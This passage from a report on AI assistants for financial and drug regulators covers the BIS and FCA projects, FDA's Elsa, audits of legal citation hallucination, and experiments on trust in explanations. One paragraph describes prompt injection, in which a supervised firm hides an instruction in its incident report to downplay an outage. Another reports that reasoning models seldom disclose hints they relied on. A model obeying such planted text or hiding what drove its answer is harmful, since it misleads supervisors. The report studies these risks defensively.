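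For an authority with a small budget, the most useful result may be that the embeddings add little. With the filter on, the best keyword method scores 0.82 and the combined system 0.83. Without adaptation, the embeddings do clearly worse than keywords. A harder test might show a larger difference between the methods, but an authority should try good keyword search and careful article labels before paying for anything else.

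Aarab also ran a small test closer to real use. He picked seven findings, and experts judged the ten results that each of the three best methods returned. The combined system had an MRR of 0.82, against 0.76 for the adapted embeddings and 0.75 for keywords. With only seven searches, moving one relevant finding from second to first place raises the MRR by 0.07, as much as the gap between the best and worst of these methods.

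The tests measured only the system's ranking, so they cannot support the paper's conclusion that the system significantly improves the efficiency and quality of supervisory decisions. Nobody timed supervisors with and without the system, or compared the supervisory measures they chose. Better access to precedent should make decisions more consistent, but if earlier teams were too lenient about some defect, it would also make later teams more likely to repeat that leniency.

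Aarab suggests that a generative model might later "translate" findings directly into proposed measures, but warns that this could introduce inaccuracies. Supervisors could also accept a finished proposal in seconds, instead of reading ten old cases and giving each some thought before choosing a measure.

### A comparison on synthetic data

The combined system's small advantage is visible only because Aarab ran every method on the same test. *Project AISE* (AI Supervisory Enablement), run by the Toronto centre of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), applies this idea to whole systems. It focuses on a virtual assistant for supervisors, with examples from retail payments supervision.

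The project compares several designs under identical conditions, including machine-readable reporting, in which firms submit data that software can process directly, and knowledge graphs, which are databases of links between things, such as "firm A depends on cloud provider B". It also includes deterministic analytics, which are fixed calculations that always give the same result, and "constrained" language models, which summarise material within set limits. The BIS wants to learn which of these add value and which add complexity that authorities can avoid.

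In the outage example from earlier, a fixed calculation could compare the time of each incident with the time of the report and list every firm that reported late. This would work without a language model if the firms had submitted the times as data and someone had entered the right deadlines. A language model would be more useful for reading the firms' explanations of what went wrong.

All data in the project are synthetic. This avoids exposing confidential files and solves Aarab's labelling problem, because whoever creates the data knows the right answers. If the creators plant 50 late reports among 1,000, they can count how many each design finds. But invented files tend to be tidier than real ones. A knowledge graph that works well when every firm has one name may fail when the same firm appears under three spellings and a former name. So an authority could not assume that the error rates,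 or possibly even the ranking of the designs, would hold for its own files.

The BIS lists unsupported outputs, weak reproducibility and unclear accountability among the risks. It also lists prompt injection, in which text inside a document acts as an instruction to the model, and manipulation of what the system retrieves. These attacks are a particular concern in supervision because many of the documents come from the firms being examined. A firm could hide an instruction in its incident report to describe the outage as minor, or word the report so that a search for serious outages is unlikely to find it.

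As safeguards, the project aims to keep outputs based on evidence, preserve provenance (a record of where each piece of information came from) and support structured human review. Provenance would help reviewers catch an invented statement, but it would help much less when a search leaves out a document, as with the missing amendment. The BIS project page does not define structured review. A sensible version might require the reviewer to record which sources she opened and what she concluded from them, which would leave more to check afterwards than a click on "approve".

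The project was ongoing when the BIS last updated the project page, on 15 April 2026, and the page gave no results. Its stated aim is to find out what authorities need before they experiment carefully with real data, so even a successful project would not test whether supervisors make better decisions.

### Five human roles in the Mills Review

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) announced a review of AI in retail finance in January 2026 and published it on 6 July, according to *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). Its author, Sheldon Mills, was an executive director of the FCA. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) is mostly about firms and consumers, but it also recommends that the FCA consider an "agentic supervisory model" for its own work.

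The review describes autonomy in terms of what the person still has to do. It distinguishes five roles, and the first four have counterparts in the proposed model.

| Human role | Division of work | What the AI could do in supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | AI helps on demand | Search and summarise |
| Collaborator | Person and AI plan and act together | Help with drafting and checking |
| Consultant | AI leads and asks for guidance | Link evidence across firms, propose further enquiries |
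| Approver | AI prepares actions, person authorises them | Prepare information requests or findings |
| Observer | AI acts within set limits, person monitors | Excluded |

Mills recommends developing the FCA's AI to the consultant and approver levels, "not Observer", so that supervisors remain responsible for key decisions and for dealing with firms. In the terms used earlier, an approver is in the loop and an observer is on the loop. The concern, according to the review's general account of the observer role, is that accountability, audits and redress become harder when nobody makes the individual decisions.

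The argument for going beyond simple assistants is that no single firm can see some harms. If an update changes a widely used AI model, each bank may notice only a slight shift in its own results, too small to act on. An authority with timely data from all the banks could see that the shift is the same everywhere. Mills also expects agents to sort firms' submissions, test evidence against the FCA's expectations and keep lists of open issues. This would require firms to supply more structured data, more continuously than through periodic returns.

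A supervisor can be an approver for some of an agent's decisions and an observer for others. Suppose an agent reads 5,000 submissions and sends 250 unusual ones to supervisors. They approve or reject what it proposes in those 250 cases, but its decision to leave the other 4,750 alone takes effect without anyone's approval, so for those they are observers at best. The recommendation also makes an exception to human engagement with firms for "agent-to-agent communication", in which the FCA's agents would deal directly with firms' agents. An automatic request for a missing date is fairly harmless, but a request for customer files could take a firm weeks of work, so someone would have to decide which messages need approval.

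Even the consultant role is ambiguous. In the review's summary, the AI recommends and the human decides, but in its diagram the AI leads and the human gives guidance. An authority that adopts the scale should specify which definition it is using.

Near-real-time monitoring could easily overload reviewers, and Mills acknowledges that overload would weaken their oversight. The law firm Slaughter and May suggests in *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* that the most pressing issue may be whether supervisory capacity can keep pace. The recommendation cites no trial of supervisory agents, so it gives the FCA no error rate for estimating how many staff the approvals would need.

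The FCA neither accepted nor rejected the supervisory model in its published response. Its chair, Ashley Alder, thanked Mills and said the recommendations built on existing work, including the authority's "own use of AI to be a smarter regulator". The decision rests with the FCA's board and executive.

### Elsa at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines and medical devices may be sold in the United States. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, announced on 2 June 2025 that the agency had launched Elsa, a generative AI assistant for its staff. Two days later, *FDA's Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that some employees found it accurate and helpful, while others said it could give wrong answers.

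In July, CNN reported more serious complaints. Three employees said Elsa had invented studies or misrepresented real ones, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* (2025). One source said, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." A CNN report carried by NBC Palm Springs' *Your Health Today* (2025) adds that Elsa could not open many of the documents reviewers need to judge whether a product is safe and effective.

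These reports show that staff had encountered the problem, but not how common it was, because nobody published the number of references Elsa produced or the share that were false. Invented studies are easier to catch than misrepresented ones. A few minutes of searching will usually reveal that a study doesn't exist, but a reviewer has to read a real study to notice that its summary is wrong. Confirming that 40 references exist, at three minutes each, would take two hours, and the reviewer would still have to check the summaries.

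Makary replied that he had not heard those specific concerns and that staff were free not to use Elsa. The FDA's parent department, the health department, said that CNN had taken information out of context and relied on disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. However, The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system* reports that the FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged the hallucination problem.

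Makary also played down Elsa's role. According to NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’*, he had earlier said that it would revolutionise the approval of drugs and devices, but told CNN that most staff used it for organising, including finding studies and summarising meetings. But Elsa invents studies, so using it to find them is unsafe. If a reviewer misses a safety study because Elsa offered three others, the error enters the review long before anyone makes a formal decision.

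In May 2026, the FDA (2026) launched Elsa 4.0, which can generate documents, analyse data, search a secured copy of web content and run custom agents. The agency also merged more than 40 sources of applications and other submissions into a platform named HALO and began connecting Elsa to it, so that staff no longer have to upload documents to each chat. This should help with missing documents but not with Elsa misreading the documents it has.

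According to the announcement, human experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and the use of outputs. A reviewer who uploaded five files herself knew what the inputs were. But if Elsa selects passages from 40 merged sources, verifying the inputs would include looking for relevant passages that it left out, which is much of the work the tool is supposed to save. The announcement gives no figures on how long verification takes or how many errors it finds.

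FDA officials gave more detail at a conference in 2026. *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, by the law firm Skadden, describes retrieval-augmented generation with traceable sources, controls on which staff can see which data, and REN Bench, an automated system for checking model outputs against the FDA's own datasets. REN Bench is a step towards continuous evaluation, though Skadden reports no scores from it. One official warned that the tools can count 100 papers that call a substance dangerous and three that don't, without judging which studies are better. He also said that answers can vary from one query to the next.

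The only accuracy figure in Skadden's account is 98%, which officials gave for the removal of confidential business information from documents before their public release. If this counts individual passages, 1,000 passages would contain about 20 mistakes. The figure does not distinguish between needless redactions, which the agency can later reverse, and disclosed trade secrets, which it cannot take back.

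AI is also getting closer to enforcement. Skadden notes that officials had publicly denied using it for enforcement or external communications, but speakers at the conference acknowledged using it in connection with warning letters about advertising. In that setting, a false statement by the AI could become an accusation against a company, as in the outage example.

Makary has since left the FDA. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that leadership turnover had made the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. But the agency has not abandoned them. BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming* reports that the FDA created its first post of deputy commissioner for technology and AI.

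### Testing the decisions themselves

Faster drug reviews would not show that Elsa improves decisions, or even that it made the reviews faster, because the FDA's leadership, staffing and data systems changed over the same period. A fair test would compare similar cases decided with and without the tool at the same time.

Aarab's system would suit such a test quite well. The ECB could give closed inspection reports to supervisors who had not worked on them, let half of them use the search system, and ask a panel to judge the proposed measures without knowing who had used it. The panel should judge both whether each measure fits the defect and whether it matches precedent, because the system could make measures more consistent with precedent without making them fit the defect better. Timing both groups would take little extra work.

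Such a study would need roughly 720 findings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in unsuitable measures from 10% to 6% at the usual 5% significance level, and more if many findings came from the same inspections. A smaller study could still reveal large time savings. The organisers would also have to remove each test case from the database first, because otherwise the system would return the finding itself as the closest match, together with the measure the original team chose.

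## Legal research tools and whether their citations hold up

Legal research tools have already been tested in roughly the way that supervisory tools need to be, and legal research is similar enough to supervision for those tests to be useful. In both, a professional asks what the rules require and must be able to defend the answer to someone who may dispute it. The rules have exceptions, differ from place to place and change over time. Legal publishers also began selling retrieval assistants early and made large promises about them. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

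### The Stanford test of three commercial tools

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such promises with 202 questions on US law. They registered the questions publicly before running the test, so they could not drop any unnoticed after seeing the results. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam preparation. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on changes in the law, and are the closest to the outage example. Twenty-two contained a legal mistake, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

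The graders first marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, then checked the citations in the correct ones. They called a correct answer grounded if its key statements cited valid and relevant sources, ungrounded if it cited nothing, and misgrounded if a cited source did not support the statement or did not apply. An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded, and as accurate if it was correct and grounded. Refusals and ungrounded answers counted as incomplete.

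The Stanford graders use a stricter sense of "grounded" than usual. A correct answer that cites a repealed circular would pass the usual test, but they would call it misgrounded.

| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| *Causes, as a share of hallucinated answers* | | | |
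| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |

(An answer can have more than one cause.)

Ask Practical Law AI's 17% hallucination rate looks low because the tool so often gave no usable answer. Among complete answers, about 46% were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to contain an error. If errors were spread evenly over the words, about 26% of all Lexis+ AI answers would contain an error at Westlaw's length. Length may therefore explain more than half of the gap between the two tools' overall rates.

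How easily a reviewer can catch an error depends on its cause. When Westlaw cited a Supreme Court decision for the opposite of what the court had held, a lawyer who opened the decision could see the mistake. Errors are much harder to spot when the search has missed the right source. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with a standard that the Supreme Court had overruled. It cited a real case that only described the old standard, and LexisNexis's own validity marker showed that case as good law. A supervisor who opens the 2021 circular in the outage example is misled in the same way.

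Small differences in the scores mean little, because a fourth person who independently graded 48 of the answers agreed with the original label in only 85% of cases.

### What the vendors objected

The first version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters, which owns both Westlaw and Practical Law, replied that the researchers had tested the wrong product. Ask Practical Law AI draws on practice guides and checklists, and the company designed it to decline questions outside them. Thomson Reuters also asked for realistic test questions and, in a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), for benchmarks and definitions agreed with the industry.

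Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told LawNext (2024) that they had asked for the Westlaw tool three times without getting access. Thomson Reuters then provided it. The Westlaw tool gave about twice as many accurate answers and about twice as many hallucinated ones as the product the company had called unsuitable.

Thomson Reuters cited internal tests showing about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to a post on Practice Source. LexisNexis told Law360 Pulse that its own research had also found a lower hallucination rate than the study did. These figures may be consistent with the study, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions and do not claim to estimate the error rate in everyday use. They would need the vendors' records of what customers ask to do that. But nobody outside the companies can judge the 90% figure without seeing the questions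 and the grading rules. Ho responded that companies that claim their systems don't hallucinate should supply the evidence.

An authority choosing a tool is in much the same position as those customers. It would probably learn more from testing the tool on two hundred of its own past questions, with answers its experts have already settled, than from either set of figures.

### Newer products and newer models

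The Stanford scores are now out of date, because LexisNexis had released a new generation of its tool before the updated study came out and language models have changed several times since. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested ChatGPT, three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. Accuracy made up half of the total score and required an answer with no incorrect elements.

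The four AI products scored within four points of one another, according to LawNext (2025). A press release from Alexi reports that its tool was 80% accurate, compared with 71% for the lawyers, who worked without AI. The Stanford test had no such human baseline. However, *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* notes that the AI products struggled with questions that spanned several jurisdictions. This weakness matters for any authority whose rules combine national and international law.

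All the market leaders were missing from the Vals test, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, so the results cannot show whether Lexis or Westlaw has improved since 2024. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. If vendors can withhold bad scores, the published scores will make the market look better than it is.

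Newer models do not always invent fewer citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight ChatGPT models released between 2023 and 2025 and checked more than 8,000 case citations. About 25% of the citations from the earlier GPT-3.5 models were false. The rate fell to 1.2% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o and rose again to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. These are minimum figures, because Liu and colleagues counted a citation as false only if the case did not exist or its name and reference did not match. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check.

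Legal AI tools also make errors unrelated to citations. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to concede, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. In supervision, a similar error might be a draft letter that cites every rule correctly but omits the most serious breach.

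### A randomised trial with law students

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that graded the work people produced with AI's help, whereas the earlier tests graded the AI's own output. Upper-level law students completed six tasks with Vincent AI, a retrieval tool; with OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers; or with no AI. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry, 2024), describes the tasks as typical work for a junior lawyer.

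Reports of the sample size differ. BABL AI's *Study Shows Legal AI Tools Can Improve Work Quality, Speed* (2025) gives 127 students for the working paper. *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, by Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives 137 for the version later published in a journal.

Both tools significantly improved work quality, whereas earlier research on GPT-4 had mostly found gains in speed. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports productivity gains of 38% to 140% across five of the tasks. If that means more work of the same quality per hour, a task that used to take an hour would take 25 to 43 minutes. Students with the retrieval tool handed in about as much invented material as students without AI. The reasoning model deepened students' analysis but also introduced new invented material.

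This result can be consistent with hallucination rates of 17% to 33% because the two studies measured different things. The Stanford graders counted any false statement in a raw answer, while the trial assessed finished work, after students had had a chance to notice and remove bad citations. The trial's measure is closer to what an authority needs to know. Its main weakness is that it tested students, whereas experienced supervisors might catch more of the errors and also gain less from the help. The trial also tested retrieval and reasoning separately, so it does not show how a tool that combines them would perform.

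### Three ways a citation can fail

A citation can look right and still be worthless, and different kinds of error need different checks. The following example uses an invented rule, question and answers.

Article 40 of a fictional Capital Code lets a bank count a loan to a small firm at 75% of its value if the firm owes the bank no more than €1 million in total. Otherwise the loan counts in full. The bank must hold capital worth 8% of the amount counted. A supervisor asks about a new loan of €500,000 to a small firm that already owes €700,000. The total is €1.2 million, so the loan counts in full and the bank needs €40,000 of capital for it. At 75%, it would need only €30,000.

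**The source does not exist.** The assistant answers that the loan counts at 75% "under Circular 2023/17 on lending to small firms", but the authority never issued such a circular. A search of the authority's register would show this within a minute, and software could run that search on every answer.

**The source exists but does not support the claim.** The assistant answers that "loans to small firms count at 75% (Article 40)". The article is real, deals with small firms and contains the figure 75%, but the answer leaves out the condition. A supervisor who opens the link and checks only that the number is there will approve an answer that leaves the bank €10,000 short.

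**The source supports the claim, but the software attached it afterwards.** This time the assistant correctly answers that the loan counts in full because the firm owes more than €1 million, and it cites Article 40, which says so. But the model wrote that sentence from patterns in its training data, and the software then looked for a passage to match. Suppose the authority later raises the limit to €1.5 million, so that the loan counts at 75%. The model still relies on the €1 million limit, and a search for text that resembles its sentence will probably find the old version of Article 40. The reader then gets a wrong answer with a citation to outdated text that supports it.

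Comparing the sentence with the source cannot reveal this last failure, but an authority could test for it by changing the limit to €1.3 million in a test copy of the documents and asking the question again. A system that answers from the documents should change its answer to 75%, while one that answers from memory will repeat its first answer.

Magesh and colleagues suspected something similar in Westlaw. They saw statements that rested on overruled cases but carried no citation, and guessed that the software added citations in a second pass and suppressed cases flagged as bad law. If they are right, a feature meant to keep out bad sources also removed the citations a lawyer would have needed to spot the problem.

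Hicks describes a free tool, Citation Lookup, that addresses the first failure by showing whether a US case exists. For the second, she recommends reading the case carefully. Lawyers also use a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned a case, to check that a decision still stands. Most authorities would have to build their own equivalent for circulars, though one authority has far fewer circulars to track than a country has court decisions.

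### Audits of links and of automatic checkers

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) measured the first failure in tools that search the web. They tried to open the links in the tools' answers. If a page didn't load, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted the link as invented if the archive had no copy. This method is approximate because the archive misses some real pages.

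By this measure, ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invented between 3% and 13% of their links. The audit also compared models that run a simple search with deep-research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports. The agents invented 10.7% of their links, against 4.8% for the simple-search models. But the audit covered only two agents, Google's with 13.3% invented links and OpenAI's with 3.5%, and Google's supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links. The average is therefore weak evidence about agents in general. The number of invented links may matter more to a reader than the rate. Google's agent gave 113 links per question, and about 15 of them were invented.

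This failure is fairly easy to repair. When Rao and colleagues let three newer models check their own links with a small program, the share of links that did not load fell below 1%, including a drop from 16% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1. A smaller model used the same program but kept proposing links it had already flagged. Between 10% and 20% of the links remained unclear, often because of paywalls or sites that block automatic visitors.

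A link that loads may still lead to a page that doesn't support the sentence, and the audit did not test for this. The repair could make this problem more common. If a model keeps its sentence and only looks for a working page to cite, it replaces a broken link, which anyone would notice, with one of the other two failures.

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI can also catch the harder errors. They planted mistakes in excerpts from real briefs filed before 2022, added case summaries written by earlier models, and asked five models to find the false citations. GPT-5, working as an agent with search tools, found 84% of them. It caught 83% of the claims that misrepresented a real case but only 53% of the wrong page references.

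It also raised many false alarms. The paper reports a combined score (F1) of 55%, which together with the 84% implies that only about 41% of the warnings were justified. About a quarter of the citations in the test were false. In a draft with fewer false citations, that share would be even smaller, and a reviewer who finds that most alarms are wrong may start to ignore them. GPT-5 also took about 15 steps per excerpt, which makes this kind of checking slow and fairly expensive.

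### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

In December 2024, Australia's employment department gave the consulting firm Deloitte a contract worth about A$440,000 to review the computer system behind automatic penalties for people on welfare. The case resembles supervision because the government was paying for independent assurance that the system followed the law.

In an August 2025 enquiry, included in papers released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, a journalist listed two books and an article cited in the report that did not appear to exist. The report also cited a real article under the wrong title to support a point about software design, though the article was about conditions on welfare payments. It included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Newsday (2025) reported that Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University,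 had raised the alarm.

In a letter released by the Department of Finance, Deloitte said that its staff used AI tools at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. They gave the tool the full list of sources. Their training had stressed checking outputs against the source material, and their review "corrected some errors" but missed others.

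The errors entered during formatting, when the research was over and attention was probably low. The client had approved AI for analysing computer code but had not agreed to its use for formatting. Ordinary reference software can format a list of sources, so using a language model added risk for very little gain. The department also does not seem to have noticed the errors before it published the report.

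The Australian government asked Deloitte to return the last instalment of A$97,587, roughly 22% of the contract, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte paid. Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*, found that the corrected version removed more than a dozen references and footnotes to works that did not exist. Deloitte maintained that its findings had not changed. If that is true, those references had never supported the findings. In November, Fortune (2025) reported similar errors in a Deloitte report for a government in Canada.

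### Counts of court filings

The researcher Damien Charlotin began the best-known database of invented citations in 2025. It contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represent themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

A British prosecutor also cited a nonexistent case, apparently taken from an AI answer in an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Judges have made the same mistake. *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (Dechert, 2026) describes a Mississippi court order, for which a law clerk had used an AI tool, that contained a nonexistent decision, false excerpts of legislation and statements from people who did not exist. The judge called the errors clerical, but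 an appeals court reassigned the case to another judge in October 2026.

The quarterly number of cases is falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases overall. Liu and colleagues described steady growth in June, but their model tests ended with late 2025, so both accounts may be right for their period. Some of the fall may also disappear as older decisions are found. The database had 1,455 cases in mid-May and has since grown by more than the quarterly figures for that period account for.

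The counts lack a denominator. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. He does not know how many filings used AI, or how many contained false citations that nobody noticed. If lawyers and litigants used AI for 100,000 filings in the third quarter, 376 cases would be about one in 270; if they used it for ten million, the rate would be about one in 27,000. The count could also fall because judges had stopped writing about a familiar problem.

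The mix of errors has a similar bias. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* cites an analysis of 3,609 errors in US cases, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% misrepresented a real case and 20% were false quotations. As with Elsa's studies, misrepresentations are harder to catch, so they are probably more common among the errors that courts miss.

Research on scientific papers offers a better method. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) compares the share of references that match no known publication with the share before language models. If 2% had no match before and 2.5% have none now (hypothetical figures), the extra half a percentage point is the estimated effect of AI. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the resulting estimate was about 147,000 invented references in four collections of papers in 2025.

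An authority that logs its assistant's answers knows from the start how many answers there were, so it can estimate how often the citations are wrong by checking a random sample. It needs this check more than a court does, because in litigation the other side has a strong incentive to look up a suspicious case. Nobody has that incentive with an internal memo, and a firm may assume that a rule cited in a letter from its supervisor is real.

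## Experiments on explanations and source links

Citation audits measure whether links are good, but the harm a bad link does depends on what readers do with it. To study this, researchers show people a mix of right and wrong answers, with and without some kind of explanation. A useful explanation leads people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. If people accept more of both, the explanation has only made the tool more persuasive.

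### Four things called explanations

In the invented Article 40 example, a small firm that already owes €700,000 borrows another €500,000, so the new loan counts in full. An assistant could support this answer in four ways, but none reliably shows how the model produced it.

A model can write reasons for its answer, such as "the total exceeds €1 million, so the 75% rate does not apply". The supervisor can check these reasons, but the model may have reached its answer another way. Models can also justify wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, obtained fluent arguments for false claims by asking ChatGPT why each claim was correct.

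An AI tool can display a chain of reasoning, the intermediate text that some models generate before they answer. This text can influence the answer, but it may omit other things that influenced it too. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to the question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. A supervisor could give such a hint by accident, by writing "I assume the 75% rate applies". The displayed reasoning might then derive 75% from Article 40 without mentioning the supervisor's assumption. But an authority can't apply the 20% figure to its own tool, because how closely displayed reasoning matches actual reasoning varies with the model and the task, according to the research reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026).

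An AI tool can link to a source, which shows the supervisor where to look but not whether the model used that document. *Cited but Unused* (2026) studies systems that misrepresent where their information came from. Its detection software is not yet accurate enough to deploy, so changing a rule in a test copy of the documents and seeing whether the answer changes is still a more practical check.

Finally, it can highlight a passage, which saves the supervisor from searching a long document. But software can choose the passage after the model has answered, and a highlight on "75%" may draw attention away from the condition in the next sentence.

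Readers often mistake a justification of an AI's answer for a record of how the AI reached it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), participants judged whether an explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes in 56.5% of cases when they saw the model's own reasoning text, and in 83% when they saw a justification that a different model had written afterwards.

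### Kim and colleagues' two studies

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Participants could ask follow-up questions and open any sources ChatGPT gave, but could not search the web themselves. When ChatGPT's first answer was right, participants ended up agreeing with it in 33 of 34 cases. When it was wrong, they still ended up agreeing in 9 of 13 cases, and were about as confident as when it was right.

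The participants then retried the same questions with suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. Their final answer stayed the same in 44 of 47 cases. This is not very surprising, because a request for confirmation goes back to the system that made the mistake, as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out, whereas a link lets the user inspect something else. In all, participants reached the right answer 11 times when ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked a source.

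With so few people, this study could only suggest what to test. The main experiment had 308 participants, who each answered eight yes-or-no style questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta's answers came alone, with a written explanation, with three links, or with both. Every participant saw each of these four formats once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers right if Theta were 90% accurate |
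|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 63% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 72% |
| Links | 73% | 68% | 69% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% | 74% |

(The last column is a calculation that assumes people would accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment.)

Written explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. Source links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, but adding a written explanation to the links cancelled most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers. Acceptance of wrong answers was high partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly.

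Links alone may be the better choice for supervisors if a missed error does much more harm than a ten-minute delay. The last column seems to favour giving people both links and explanations, since most answers from a good tool are right and the explanation persuades people to accept them. But the experiment had only two possible answers, so rejecting a right one meant giving a wrong one. A supervisor who doubts a right answer can spend ten minutes looking up the rule instead. All four figures are also well below Theta's assumed 90%, so these reviewers would have done better to accept everything. That is a warning about asking people to review answers in a field they don't know, but it doesn't tell us how experts would do.

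Links helped, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on one. When Theta gave a wrong answer, participants got the question right 37% of the time if they clicked a link, compared with 24% if they had links but didn't click. Some of that difference may come from more careful people clicking more. Even when participants clicked, they accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

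In Kim and colleagues' study, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two thirds, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, against 83% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by chance in only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the gap. But 70% is still high, given that anyone could refute the Brazil answer by dividing two numbers. Many retrieval errors, such as the outage assistant's "24 hours", involve no contradiction.

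### Trust in random citations

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) studied how much people trusted a chatbot's answers, whereas Kim and colleagues measured what people did. Each of the 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw no citations, one or five. Some of the groups with citations got pages that a web search had found for the finished answer, and the others got random pages that the software had found for earlier participants' questions.

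Average trust was 7.7 without citations, 8.1 with one and 8.2 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant, so a single citation seems to produce most of the increase in trust.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but their evidence for this is weak. In their statistical model, having a citation adds 0.39 points and having a random one subtracts 0.27, for a net gain of about 0.13. They do not report whether this gain differs reliably from zero. Their only direct comparison is between answers with random citations that people had checked, which scored 7.55, and answers without citations, which scored 7.73. The difference was not significant.

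Participants checked a citation for only about 10% of the answers that had one. Checking meant hovering over a number to see the web address, which is a much weaker test than reading the page. People who checked trusted the answer less, but doubt may have led them to check. Those who saw a random citation this way did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less, which is worrying for any authority that relies on staff to notice when a tool's links become unreliable. The experiment did not record whether the answers were right, so it cannot show how much of the trust was misplaced.

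### Retrieved passages against written explanations

Of the 2026 experiments, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues) is the closest to supervisory work. An AI had filled in a table with facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the entries were wrong. The 162 participants had to mark each entry as correct or incorrect. One group had the full article, another had three paragraphs that a keyword search had retrieved from it, and a third had an explanation that a language model had written.

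| Aid | Time per entry | Accuracy | Right entries accepted | Wrong entries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 91% | 26% |
| Three passages | 33 seconds | 83% | 84% | 19% |
| Written explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 98% | 60% |

(The last two columns are approximate. They follow from the reported accuracy, the overall acceptance rate and the 30% share of wrong entries.)

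The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, but people with the written explanation missed about three times as many errors as people with the passages. They offset this by almost never rejecting a correct entry. An authority that measured only accuracy would not see this difference and might choose the written explanation because it is fastest.

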